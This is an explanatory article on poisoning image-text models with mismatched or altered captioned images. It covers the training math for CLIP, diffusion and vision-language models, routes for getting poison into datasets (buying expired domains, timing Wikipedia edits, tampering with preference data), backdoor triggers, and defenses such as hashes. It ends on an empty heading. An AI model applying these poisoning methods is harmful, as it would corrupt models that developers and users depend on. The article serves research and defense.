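# Mismatched image-caption pairs as a way to poison generative models

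## How models learn from captioned images, and what a mismatched pair does

Data poisoning means planting false or misleading examples in a machine-learning model's training data. Models that search, draw or describe pictures learn from image-text pairs, each an image with the caption or other text stored beside it. A pair is mismatched if its text does not describe its image. Most mismatched pairs are accidents, and any large set of web pictures contains many of them. A poison pair is one that somebody planted to change what a model learns. The simplest case is a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog asleep on a rug".

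Much of the text in these pairs began as alt text, the wording in a web page's code that stands in for an image the browser cannot display. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a public collection of several billion pairs whose captions came from alt text. Visitors to a page normally never see this text, as *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out, so few people notice when it is wrong. It is also often useless. When Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) gathered 1.8 billion pairs for *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, they had to discard strings such as "1920x1080" and "alt_img", and the samples they print from the finished set still include "thumbnail for version as of 21". Newer datasets often use machine-written captions instead, but the models that write them also depend on training with captioned images.

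### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs from the web, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch of N pairs the program compares every image with every caption. That gives an N × N grid of similarities, with the N real pairs on the diagonal and N² − N wrong combinations everywhere else. Training minimises a contrastive loss:

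$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption j, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from good matches. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for an image, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for a caption. Lowering the loss moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To label a new picture, a user compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and picks the closest.

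A mismatched pair can affect a training step much more than a correct pair that the model has already learned. Let p_ij be the probability that the model gives to caption j for image i. A training step raises the similarity of an image with its own caption in proportion to 1 − p_ii, and lowers its similarity with every other caption in proportion to p_ij. Suppose a reasonably good model is trained on a cat photograph captioned "a dog asleep on a rug", and another pair in the batch has the caption "a cat on a windowsill". The model might give the false caption a probability of 0.02 and the windowsill caption 0.90. The step then raises the photograph's similarity with the dog caption with a strength of 0.98, and lowers its similarity with the cat caption with a strength of 0.90. For a correct pair that the model already matches with probability 0.95, the step raises the similarity with a strength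 of only 0.05.

A single false pair therefore changes the model much more than a single familiar true pair does. Its effect usually fades, because later batches contain many correctly captioned cats, and the weaker the model's link between cat pictures and the word "cat" has become, the more each true pair strengthens it. Many planted pairs that all caption cats as dogs keep pushing the model toward the same error, which levels off where their effect balances that of the true pairs.

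Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, note that a model can fit a false pair by moving the image's embedding, the caption's, or both. It can also memorise the one odd picture without changing how it represents cats in general. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured this kind of memorisation by comparing models trained on a given pair with models trained without it, and scoring how much better the pair matched in the first group. They shuffled the captions of 500 pairs out of 5,000. The shuffled pairs scored 0.586 for memorisation and the untouched ones 0.440, against 0.438 for correct pairs in a run without shuffling. The false captions therefore strongly affected how the model stored their own pictures but had almost no effect on how it stored the others.

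Mismatched pairs therefore "wash out" only in the sense that the model still learns the general association between cats and "cat". It can still memorise an individual false pair, so a handful of pairs may be enough for an attacker who cares about one particular photograph. Accidental mismatches also do harm. When Wang and colleagues removed up to about 100 of the most memorised examples and retrained the model, its image features worked better for classifying objects. Their main runs went through a small dataset a hundred times, which encourages memorisation, but the badly captioned examples were also the most memorised when the model trained on each pair only once.

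Many newer encoders swap the loss above for a sigmoid version, which *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) writes as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, s_{ij} + b)\big)$$

with z_ij equal to +1 for a real pair and −1 for any other combination. The function σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ (now a multiplier) and b are numbers that the model learns. Each cell of the grid becomes its own yes-or-no question. A false pair still pulls its image and caption together under this loss; the strength of the pull just no longer depends on which other captions share the batch. Contrastive training on large, noisy sets of pairs remains the dominant way to make such encoders, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026).

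### Drawing an image from a caption

Text-to-image models, which draw an image from a written prompt, mostly learn by repairing damage. In the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced, a separate network first compresses the training image into a smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program then mixes random noise ε into z, a little or a lot depending on a step number t. The model receives the noisy grid z_t, the step number and an encoding c(y) of the caption y, and has to guess the noise:

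$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, c(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the model's prediction, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes some of the noise it predicts, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

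The caption enters through cross-attention. Every position in the image grid produces a query vector, and every word of the caption produces a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the layer computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The entry of A for position i and word j is the word's weight at that position, and each position receives a blend of the words' value vectors in those proportions. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights as maps and found that the word "bear" has high weight at the pixels that show the bear. When they changed a word in the prompt but reused the old maps, they could get a new object in the old composition. Cross-attention links words to regions of the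 picture, so a false word in a caption affects the model through this layer.

When a picture of a cat is captioned as a dog, the false word teaches the model little at low noise, because the cat is still recognisable and the model can guess the noise with hardly any help from the caption. Under heavy noise, the caption is the best clue available. It describes a dog but the original image shows a cat, so the model can reduce its error by associating the vectors for "dog" with cat-like shapes. These heavy-noise steps matter a good deal for the finished image, since Hertz and colleagues found that an image's structure is settled early in generation, when the noise is heaviest.

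A single mismatched pair has little effect because the guess with the smallest squared error is an average over all the training images that could lie behind the same noisy grid and caption. If one picture in ten thousand captioned "dog" shows a cat, a perfectly fitted model should draw a cat for about one "dog" prompt in ten thousand. To get mostly cats, an attacker would then have to supply most of the pairs captioned "dog", but Shan and colleagues corrupted words for which clean pairs still well outnumbered poisoned ones. They attribute this to the variety of clean pairs, which differ in wording, composition and appearance, so the updates they cause partly interfere with one another. An attacker can choose plain captions and typical cats whose updates all push the model in the same direction. Shan and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind their attack's design, and it fits the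 results.

In the clean version of Stable Diffusion 2, the cross-attention map for "hat" highlighted the shape of a hat. After the model was trained with 200 poison pairs, the map for "hat" highlighted a banana, and the map for "handbag" highlighted a fork.

The newest generators differ in design and training method. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a model that processes text and image together in one space and trains by flow matching, in which the model predicts a direction from noise to image. *JUICE* (2026) shows that, for the usual straight path, this amounts to a denoising loss with different weights on the steps. The prediction is still conditioned on the caption, so a false caption corrupts what the model learns in the same way.

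### Describing an image in words

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and answers questions about it or describes it. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a convenient specimen because its parts are few. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into features, a small connecting network converts these into what *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls "visual words", and a language model reads them ahead of the text and predicts what comes next. For an image x, with any instruction that goes with it, and a caption of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

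$$L = -\sum_{n}\log p(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1},\,x)$$

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only tokens in the answer count toward the loss, not those in the user's question. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the LLaVA team first trained only the connecting network, on 595,000 image-text pairs. They then trained the language model as well, on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses.

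If a picture of a cat asleep on a rug is captioned "a dog asleep on a rug", only the word "dog" is false. At that word, the training step raises the score of "dog" in proportion to 1 − p(dog) and lowers the score of "cat" in proportion to p(cat). This is the same rule as in CLIP, with a vocabulary in place of a batch of captions. During LLaVA's first stage, only the connecting network is trained, so it starts to translate cat features into visual words that prompt the language model to write "dog".

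A VLM's next-word loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, so if one in a thousand cat pictures is accidentally captioned "dog", the model should give "dog" a probability of about 0.001. A VLM that always writes the most probable next word, the procedure that *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) sets out, will still write "cat". Planted pairs change that word only once they make "dog" more probable than "cat".

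These families are becoming less distinct. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) reports that SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, adds a captioning loss to its sigmoid loss, and that another recent encoder has dropped the contrastive loss.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The clearest measurements of how many wrong labels a network can tolerate come from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and a network still classified more than 90 percent of the test digits correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. That small excess was enough because random errors are spread across all the wrong digits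 and roughly cancel.

A further experiment kept 20 noisy labels per clean one but made one wrong label increasingly more common than the others. Accuracy held up until that label was about as common as the true one, then dropped. Captioning a set of cat images "dog" creates this kind of skewed error. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a robustness result for errors spread evenly over the labels. It leaves errors that depend on the class, which an attacker would naturally choose, to future work.

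Neither work assumes an adversary or deals with free text. For captions, the best evidence on accidental noise is the model that Jia and colleagues trained on 1.8 billion barely filtered image-caption pairs. The scale of the data made up for the noise, and the model correctly classified 76.4 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object categories, without having trained on any ImageNet pictures.

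A large training set does not necessarily protect a model against poisoning, because mismatched pairs compete only with correctly matched pairs that bear on the same association. An attacker does not need to rival all 1.8 billion pairs, most of which concern neither cats nor dogs. There may be few relevant pairs for an obscure object, and there are none for a strange visual pattern that appears only in the attacker's images.

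### Kinds of poison and the usual attacker

Researchers sort poison pairs by whether a person could spot them. In a dirty-label pair the mismatch is in plain view, as with the cat captioned "dog". In a clean-label pair the text fits what a person sees, while the image carries hidden changes that mislead the model. A second distinction concerns the purpose. Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to one chosen image or concept. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch, 16 pixels on a side. The two distinctions cross:

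| | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Cat photographs captioned "dog" | Photographs of all sorts of things, each with the checkerboard added, captioned "dog" |
| Clean-label | Dog photographs captioned "dog", with faint changes that give them the features of a cat | Dog photographs captioned "dog", with the trigger added |

The bottom right corner is a slightly inexact match, because in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) count a backdoor as clean-label whenever the attacker leaves a correct caption unchanged, even if the trigger is visible.

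The same mismatched pair also has different effects on different models. CLIP or a VLM trained on enough cat images captioned "dog" will mistake a cat for a dog. A text-to-image model trained on them will draw a cat when prompted for a dog. In that case, "dog" is the target concept, which the attacker wants to corrupt, and "cat" is the destination concept, which the model draws instead.

The standard assumption is that the attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training data and choose their contents, but cannot interfere with the training itself. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attributes this vulnerability to developers collecting pairs from the open web. It attacks through the captions, while most earlier work attacked through the images. Carlini and Terzis also assume the attacker has no control over what people later build on the poisoned model. Shan and colleagues give the attacker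 a copy of an open text-to-image model for preparing the poison. They test both training from scratch and continued training, in which a developer updates a finished model on newly collected pairs. Some earlier backdoors for diffusion models required far more access, such as control over the training loss. Huang and colleagues classify such attacks as training manipulation, which endangers people who download finished models from strangers. They assume a defender who controls the training but does not know the trigger, the target, the amount of poison or which pairs contain it.

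### Measuring attacks and detectors

A detector's recall is the share of poison pairs it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags. Because poison is rare, the false positive rate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 300 of them poison, a detector with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate catches 297 poison pairs but also flags 29,997 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs is poison. A developer with billions of pairs may be willing to delete every flagged pair, but anyone trying to find out who planted the poison has to sort through mostly clean ones.

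Studies usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, but they differ in what they count as a test case. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and, for targeted poisoning, measured the fraction that gave a chosen image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images of the target concept with each poisoned model and counted those that a CLIP classifier assigned to any other concept, whether or not the destination concept had appeared. Even a clean generator can score up to 8 percent on this measure. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate how well the prompt described the image on a five-point scale, and counted the two lowest ratings as successes. A 40 percent success rate therefore means that the attack worked in four out of ten training runs in the first study, but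 that four out of ten generated images were wrong in the second.

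## How mismatched pairs enter a training set

Experiments on poisoning usually start with the false pairs already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get them there when an outsider cannot know in advance which pages a crawler will collect. Many mismatched pairs also enter without an attacker, often through the same gaps in data collection.

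### Accidents

Some accidental mismatches come from careless writing. *Concadia* (2021), a set of about 97,000 captioned Wikipedia images, excludes pictures whose alt text was only a file name or a note telling the reader to see the caption. Careful writers make mistakes too. In *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022), Yu, Yao and colleagues adapted a tool for testing captioning software so that it searched for labelling errors. It found 151 in MS COCO Caption, a standard training set with captions written by people.

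Other mismatches arise later, because of how large datasets are distributed. Copyright, privacy and storage costs stop most maintainers from publishing billions of pictures. Many instead publish a list of web addresses and captions, such as LAION-5B, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The download may happen years after the maintainers collected the captions, and the pictures at those addresses can change or disappear in the meantime. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38 percent of the webpages that existed in 2013 are no longer accessible.

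A dead link does little harm, because the downloader skips the pair. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of DataComp, another list of links, in which 76.1 percent of 372 million links still returned a file. A link that returns the wrong file creates a mismatched pair. Huang and colleagues found that some pictures in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 list of 3.3 million pairs, were just the notice "this image is no longer available". The links still worked and the list kept the old captions, so each notice entered the training set with a description of the photograph it had replaced.

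*Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of a photograph collection from about 1.8 million links, mentions the related problem of web error pages delivered as images. Its downloader keeps a file only after checking that every byte has arrived. This check does not catch placeholder images, though, because they are complete, valid image files.

Nobody chooses the image or the text in these cases, so the errors are fairly random and mostly cancel out. For example, the same notice may appear with one caption about a beach and another about a wedding.

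### The birthday cake

While ranking the pictures in Conceptual Captions by how isolated each one was among the model's embeddings, Huang and colleagues also found that very similar pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times, about 0.03 percent of the data. The caption was always "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". It is clumsy but describes the picture, so the pair is repeated rather than mismatched.

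Repetition gives the model a shortcut. Ordinary pictures of cakes vary, as do their captions, so a model has to learn what the cakes have in common. When hundreds of nearly identical pictures share one caption, any distinctive detail in them predicts that caption every time, and the detail rarely appears with a different one. The model may then respond to the detail even in a photograph of something else, which is how a backdoor works. In the same researchers' experiments, a deliberate backdoor that used a small patch succeeded on every test image at a poison rate of 0.01 percent, a third of the cake's share.

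The researchers tested the idea on two models, one that they had trained on Conceptual Captions and one that the OpenCLIP project had trained on a larger collection, Conceptual 12M, and released publicly. They used an optimisation procedure to search each model for the visual pattern that would act as the cake's trigger. When they pasted the recovered patterns onto ordinary ImageNet photographs, the patterns succeeded 92.38 percent of the time on their own model and 98.92 percent on the OpenCLIP model.

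The patterns came from optimising against the finished models, not from cropping the cake picture. Such a search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor. The cleanest test would be to retrain without the copies and search again. Even so, the effect is strikingly large for a public model, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

Many developers now remove duplicates for other reasons. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open set of 103.8 million images for training image generators, drawn partly from the old LAION lists. To stop models from memorising pictures, the team removed nearly 22 million exact or almost exact copies, then another 5.2 million near-copies such as crops and mirror images. This would cut a repeated picture down to one copy, but it might not remove every cake picture, because the team deliberately kept pictures that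 were only similar, such as different frames from one series.

### False text on ordinary pages

The simplest deliberate method is to put pictures on a website with false alt text and wait for a crawler. The attacker can't control whether anyone collects the pairs or whether they survive filtering. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion pairs and kept fewer than 4 percent after filtering for size, attractiveness, safety, duplication and source. They also used several vision-language models to write new captions for every remaining image. A developer who trains only on such captions avoids the false alt text, but an attacker may still be able to alter an image so that it misleads the captioning model.

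Crawled data is hard to check because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI and other security agencies, suggests trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. However, this rule favours repeated pairs, so the birthday cake might well have passed if its copies came from different sites, while a photograph that its owner had posted only once would fail.

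In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The nearest practice outside research is artists altering their own pictures before posting them, though they normally leave the text accurate.

### Buying the address of an old picture

Datasets distributed as lists of links give an attacker a more dependable method. When a website owner lets a domain name registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and replace the pictures at its old image addresses for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different pictures at the same address.

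The attacker controls only the image, since the caption is fixed in the published list, but can still choose which captions to target. An attacker who wants cats captioned as dogs can search the list for captions that mention dogs, buy the domains that host those images, and put pictures of cats there.

To find out how much was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if it no longer existed in the internet's directory, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Five of the datasets with captioned images came out as follows:

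| Dataset | Pairs (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Newer lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for $1,000 on the day of its release, because gathering the links had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed by then.

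An attack on an old list works only if people still download its pictures. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error each time so that no picture entered anyone's data. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's addresses on their domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 such downloads. The DataComp crawl of 2026 shows that developers still fetch pictures from lists of links on a very large scale.

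Carlini and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could do damage without writing any captions. For each of ten object names, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 captions that contained the word and came from domains that could be bought for no more than $1,000 in total. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced the pictures for each word's captions with a single unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP model. The model gave six of the ten substitute pictures the false label, although each attack used only 0.00025 percent of the data. In the same run, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions labeled unsafe in the dataset, and a safety filter that works on CLIP embeddings wrongly flagged nine of them. These rates are rough, since all twenty results come from one trained model.

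The kind of duplicate removal that Aubin and colleagues used would catch a thousand copies of one picture, but it would probably miss a thousand different cat photographs paired with captions about dogs. Recaptioning would protect better against the different photographs, because each cat would get a new caption about a cat.

### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. Among the domains with more than ten pictures in Conceptual Captions, only one clearly met both conditions. It belonged to a domain-name speculator and returned an advertisement for every image request. This produces mismatched pairs, but they don't seem to have been intended to poison a model.

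The researchers found no match in LAION-400M, but the evidence there is weaker. About 175 million of its pictures had changed within five months of release, many no doubt only in size or format. The changed pictures were spread over 4.1 million domains, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, so they could have missed a small attack.

Later lists of incidents have not added much. A memo from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the Pravda network's efforts to influence AI systems and Wikipedia, a study of warfarin dosing, and the 2023 study of Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues. Only the last deals with captioned web images, and its researchers did not poison anyone's data.

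### Fingerprints for pictures

The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one bit of the file completely changes the hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any file whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

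Keeping only the pictures that match their original hashes makes a dataset much smaller. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the rest. A user who requires matching hashes therefore loses two thirds of the data to guard against an attack that nobody has documented, and the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more pictures, but an attacker could craft false pictures to match it.

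The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. Three more datasets had appeared without hashes since the researchers first released their findings.

Another solution is to store the pictures themselves, as *Public Domain 12M* does. Its makers can do so because they understand the images to be in the public domain. An archive prevents later changes, but it also preserves whatever the links returned when the pictures were downloaded. Hashes have the same limit, since they can show that a picture has not changed but cannot show that its caption was ever right.

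### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Some datasets come from periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit, most notably Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches a page before they do, the false version stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an edit deliberately timed to be copied before it is undone.

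English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32 percent of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of articles. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2.

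The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. They say an attacker would be unlikely to reach them in practice, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. They analyzed articles as training text for language models. With captioned images, an editor can change the alt text, the caption and the choice of picture, and so briefly controls both halves of the pair. A dataset of Wikipedia images would include the change if its makers worked from a snapshot taken before the edit was reverted.

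The researchers estimate that waiting a day before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Copying the articles in random order would also help. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, and the NSA was still recommending both measures in 2025. Vandalism on Wikipedia is common, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any cases where someone timed it to be included in a snapshot.

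### Shared fine-tuning sets

After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of pairs, which they may get from someone else. Whoever publishes such a set controls both the images and the text. A given number of poison pairs also makes up a much larger share of this set than of the billions of pairs in the main training data.

However, people look at small sets more closely. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Alignment Illusion* that obvious mismatches are hard to use at this stage because reviewers and filters are likely to notice them. The earlier fine-tuning attacks they discuss are laboratory experiments, which cannot show how often anyone tries this with public datasets.

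Later training can also undo some of the damage. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. They then trained it further on clean human preference data, and the false association steadily weakened.

### Preference data

This further training is itself a way in. Developers show people two images for the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the generator to produce more of what people choose. The practice is now common: Duan and colleagues found it in every image generator in their survey that had a public technical report from August 2025 or later. Often a separate reward model first learns to predict the choices, by minimising

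$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)\right]$$

where r is the score for an image given the prompt p, x_w is the image that people preferred and x_l is the one they rejected. The function σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. If the preferred images for prompts about fruit keep showing strawberries and the rejected ones never do, the reward model learns to score strawberries highly, and the generator then learns to draw them.

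In one version of Duan and colleagues' BadReward attack, the attacker supplies a prompt, two images and the choice between them. In the other, honest annotators make the choice. The preferred image in this second version looks like a good picture of what the prompt describes, but carries faint changes that make an image encoder treat it as a picture of something else. Annotators can't see the mismatch, so this is a clean-label attack. Its trigger is an ordinary word such as "fruit", and it works only if the attacker has a copy of the encoder that the developer uses.

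The researchers poisoned 2 percent of the preference data and tried six associations on two generators, with two training methods for each. Before the attack, 6.25 percent of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated for the fruit prompts contained strawberries. Afterwards, as many as 96.88 percent did. An attempt to make the same generator draw all cats in anime style mostly failed. Only 1.95 percent of the cat pictures had that style with one training method, and 15.62 percent with the other. The researchers suspect that the generator was already poor at anime style, so the false reward had little to reinforce.

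Inspection caught little of the poison. In a small blind test of 120 pairs, annotators preferred the altered image in 91.67 percent of pairs and flagged fewer than 1 percent as odd. The best of six statistical detectors caught 6.4 percent of the poison at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

It is much less clear how an attacker would get such images in front of annotators. Duan and colleagues state that they assume the attacker can access the annotation process, and they describe no case of anyone doing so outside research. Their attacker must also be able to submit images. A hired worker who only chooses between pictures the developer supplies could give false verdicts but could not plant an altered picture.

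## How a few false captions move an image in CLIP

Many other systems reuse CLIP's encoders, so an error in CLIP can spread to them. Text-to-image models reuse the text encoder. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 mainly used CLIP-style text encoders, according to *i1* (2026), and many recent ones combine CLIP with a language model. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists two CLIP text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and one in FLUX.1. Both models also use a language model called T5. FLUX.2 uses a language model and no CLIP encoder.

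Vision-language models reuse the image encoder instead. Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026) write in *Penguin-VL* that the prevailing practice is to start from a contrastively trained encoder, such as CLIP or its successor SigLIP, although they built their own from a text-only language model and report better results. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a ranking of encoder and language model combinations in which the top nine all used SigLIP 2.

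Some data filters need both encoders to compute a pair's alignment score, the similarity between its image and caption embeddings, and discard pairs that score low. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) tested such a filter with a clean CLIP model. A filter that uses a poisoned model could let through the mismatched pairs that the model has learned to treat as matches.

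A false pair can change the image encoder, the text encoder or both, and that determines which of these systems inherits the error.

### One photograph, many false captions

Carlini and Terzis tried to make CLIP give one chosen photograph a false label. For example, to get a photograph of a dog labeled "basketball", an attacker adds it to the training data several times, each time with a different caption about basketballs.

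The researchers found captions in two ways. One was to search the training set for captions containing the word, which turned up some misleading ones, such as "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", but most were good enough. The other was to use the 80 sentence patterns, such as "a photo of a basketball", that CLIP's developers wrote for testing it as a classifier. An attacker who uses these has to guess how people will later query the model. Researchers still study the same attack, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes both ways of finding captions.

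CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker can only try to move the photograph's embedding closer to "a photo of a basketball" than to the other descriptions a user might compare it with.

### Why the image moves more easily than the words

Training can fit a false pair by moving either the photograph's embedding or the caption's. If it moves only the caption's, the photograph's embedding stays where it was and the attack fails.

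Carlini and Terzis avoided this by varying the captions. With twenty different captions, training could move all twenty text embeddings toward the dog photograph, but it is simpler to move the one image embedding toward the captions. The text embeddings are also harder to move because words such as "basketball" occur in many correct pairs, which keep pulling them back toward images of real basketballs. The dog photograph has no correct pair of its own in the training set, although other dog pictures still train the model to place it near dog captions.

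Varied captions also help the false label carry over to sentences that the attacker did not plant. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the text embeddings stay fixed, and any two captions about basketballs have similarity ρ. The image embedding that best fits K false captions points toward their average. Its similarity with a new caption about basketballs is then

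$$s(K) = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.60 for one false caption, 0.70 for three and 0.77 for 35. It can never exceed √0.6, about 0.775. Details specific to each caption, such as a child or a driveway, partly cancel in the average, leaving what the captions have in common. Most of the gain comes from the first few captions, which may help explain why so few can be enough. The calculation leaves out the other captions in each batch, which push the image away, so it cannot predict success rates.

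The same reasoning suggests that an attacker could corrupt a word instead by attaching similar captions to many different pictures. Carlini and Terzis report that they could also attack the text embedding, but their published experiments focus on images.

### Three pairs in three million

In the main experiment, the researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). They chose target photographs at random from images held out of training, and each false label at random from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They planted between 1 and 512 pairs for each target.

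With three false pairs among the 3 million, about 40 percent of the 32 models gave the photograph the chosen label. A random guess would pick that label one time in a thousand. With only 32 models, the 40 percent figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but chance could not plausibly explain it. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so a developer checking overall accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

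In the larger dataset, attacks with 15 false pairs succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that a dataset five times as large "isn't much harder" to poison. This slightly understates the difficulty, since the attack used five times as many pairs and worked half as often. The two datasets also differ in ways other than size. Still, writing 15 captions takes an attacker very little work.

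*ToxicTextCLIP* tested the same basic attack on 24 photographs at once, with 35 ordinary false captions for each. The attack succeeded for 15 of the photographs when the false pairs were among a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, and for 16 when they were among a million from YFCC.

Carlini and Terzis also ran a test that helps show which embedding had moved. They discarded the text encoder and trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings of 50,000 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures. This classifier gave the target photograph the false label if and only if the full CLIP model did. Because the classifier used only image embeddings, the photograph's embedding must have moved. Training on correct labels did not fix the error, presumably because none of them belonged to the target photograph.

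### A patch that works on any picture

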